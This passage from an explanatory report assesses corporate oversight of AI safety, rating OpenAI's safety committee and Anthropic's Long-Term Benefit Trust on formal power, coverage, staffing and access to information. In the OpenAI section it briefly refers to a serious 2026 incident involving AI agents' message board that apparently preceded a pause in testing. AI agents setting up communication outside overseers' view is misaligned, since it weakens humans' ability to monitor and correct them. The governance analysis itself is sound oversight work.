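| Blocked or changed decisions | Shown for releases before May 2026 | Sworn testimony, without models, dates or lengths |
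| Dissent | Unknown | No public record of votes or written objections |
| Remediation | Unknown | The committee oversees the Hugging Face investigation, but its findings are not public |
| Time and staff | Unknown | Part-time members, with no publicly known dedicated staff |
| Access to raw information | Unknown | Briefings and one outside report, with no evidence of direct access to logs |
| Separation from the company's board | Contradicted for most Foundation directors | Nine of 11 sit on both boards |

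The evidence suggests that the committee has influenced when OpenAI releases models, so it is not purely ceremonial. There is not enough evidence to say whether it has real authority over training, testing and internal use, where the most serious known incident of 2026 began. Its staffing is a reason for doubt, but does not prove that it lacks influence.

The most useful disclosure would be when the committee learned about the agents' message board and what it did before testing resumed on 7 July, because each possible answer would call for a different remedy. If nobody had told the committee, its coverage has a serious gap. If it knew and objected but testing went ahead, its approval right is weaker than the agreements suggest. If it knew and agreed, it had influence but either misjudged the risk or lacked the time to understand it.

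OpenAI could publish this in the public report on progress towards its mission, which the agreements require at least once a year. The first report seemed due around late October 2026, but none appears to have come out by mid-November. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to cover how the committee used its powers, what resources it had and how it learned of incidents. The agreements do not appear to require that much detail, so a report might not change most of the marks. The attorneys general could press for more, since OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly and California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

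### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, and Anthropic said they would choose a majority of the board within four years. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government.

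As announced, the trustees have no vote on individual releases, unlike OpenAI's committee. To change a release, they would have to persuade management informally or rely on directors who share their concerns. If those directors acted on the trustees' concerns 70% of the time, and management gave way in 70% of those cases, a concern raised through directors would change the outcome about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

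The Trust has appointed directors, including Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that its power to appoint exists in practice, but not that the trustees chose people management would have opposed, or that the new directors have changed a safety decision. An assessor should count how many current directors owe their seats to the Trust, then look for votes in which they differed from the others.

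Shareholders may be able to take the Trust's powers away. Anthropic's announcement described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the Trust might therefore be powerless, and criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details. Whether he is right depends on the size of the majority required and who holds the shares. The provision may matter little if founders and employees who support the Trust can block a change. If a few investors can force one through, the trustees will hesitate to upset them. Delaware companies file their certificates of incorporation publicly, so an assessor can look for the voting thresholds there.

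The Trust's rights to information looked modest in these early documents. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic promised it notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 left decisions on the most capable models to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust. The trustees would have had a chance to object, but they would have been relying on reports that the company had prepared. Anthropic has since replaced this framework, so an assessor should check whether the requirement to share still applies.

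| Sign | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power to stop a release | Contradicted as a direct power | The Trust elects directors and has no vote on releases under the 2023 design |
| Coverage | Unknown | The 2024 framework promised notice of some decisions, but Anthropic has replaced it |
| Blocked or changed decisions | Shown for board seats, unknown for safety | Appointments alone do not reveal a changed release |
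| Dissent | Unknown | The appointments do not show how trustees or their directors disagree with management |
| Remediation | Unknown | These documents do not say whether the Trust follows up on findings |
| Time and staff | Unknown | These documents do not give the trustees' hours or support |
| Access to raw information | Unknown | Notice and prepared reports do not amount to access to logs or models |
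| Separation from the company | Shown in part | Trustees have no financial stake, but shareholders may be able to change the Trust |

Several of these marks are based on documents from 2023 and 2024, so an assessor should treat "unknown" as a question to put to Anthropic. A strict assessor also leaves out good decisions that the Trust may have had nothing to do with. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, counts as evidence of the Trust's authority only if the trustees asked for it or shaped its terms.

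On this evidence, the Trust has real influence over who sits on Anthropic's board, but its influence on safety decisions is unproven. OpenAI's committee has a stronger record of changing safety decisions, because its chair has testified to specific interventions. The Trust may have more power in a crisis, since a board with a majority of its appointees could replace the chief executive. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is a reason to be cautious about how well that power would work.

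The disclosure that would change this verdict most is a list of the safety decisions that the trustees, or the directors they chose, saw in advance over the past year, with any changes they obtained. A single costly change that management had opposed would be good evidence of real authority over safety. If the list were long but showed no changes, the assessor would need early drafts to find out whether Anthropic had anticipated the trustees' objections. An empty list would mean the Trust had had little chance to influence those decisions except by choosing directors.
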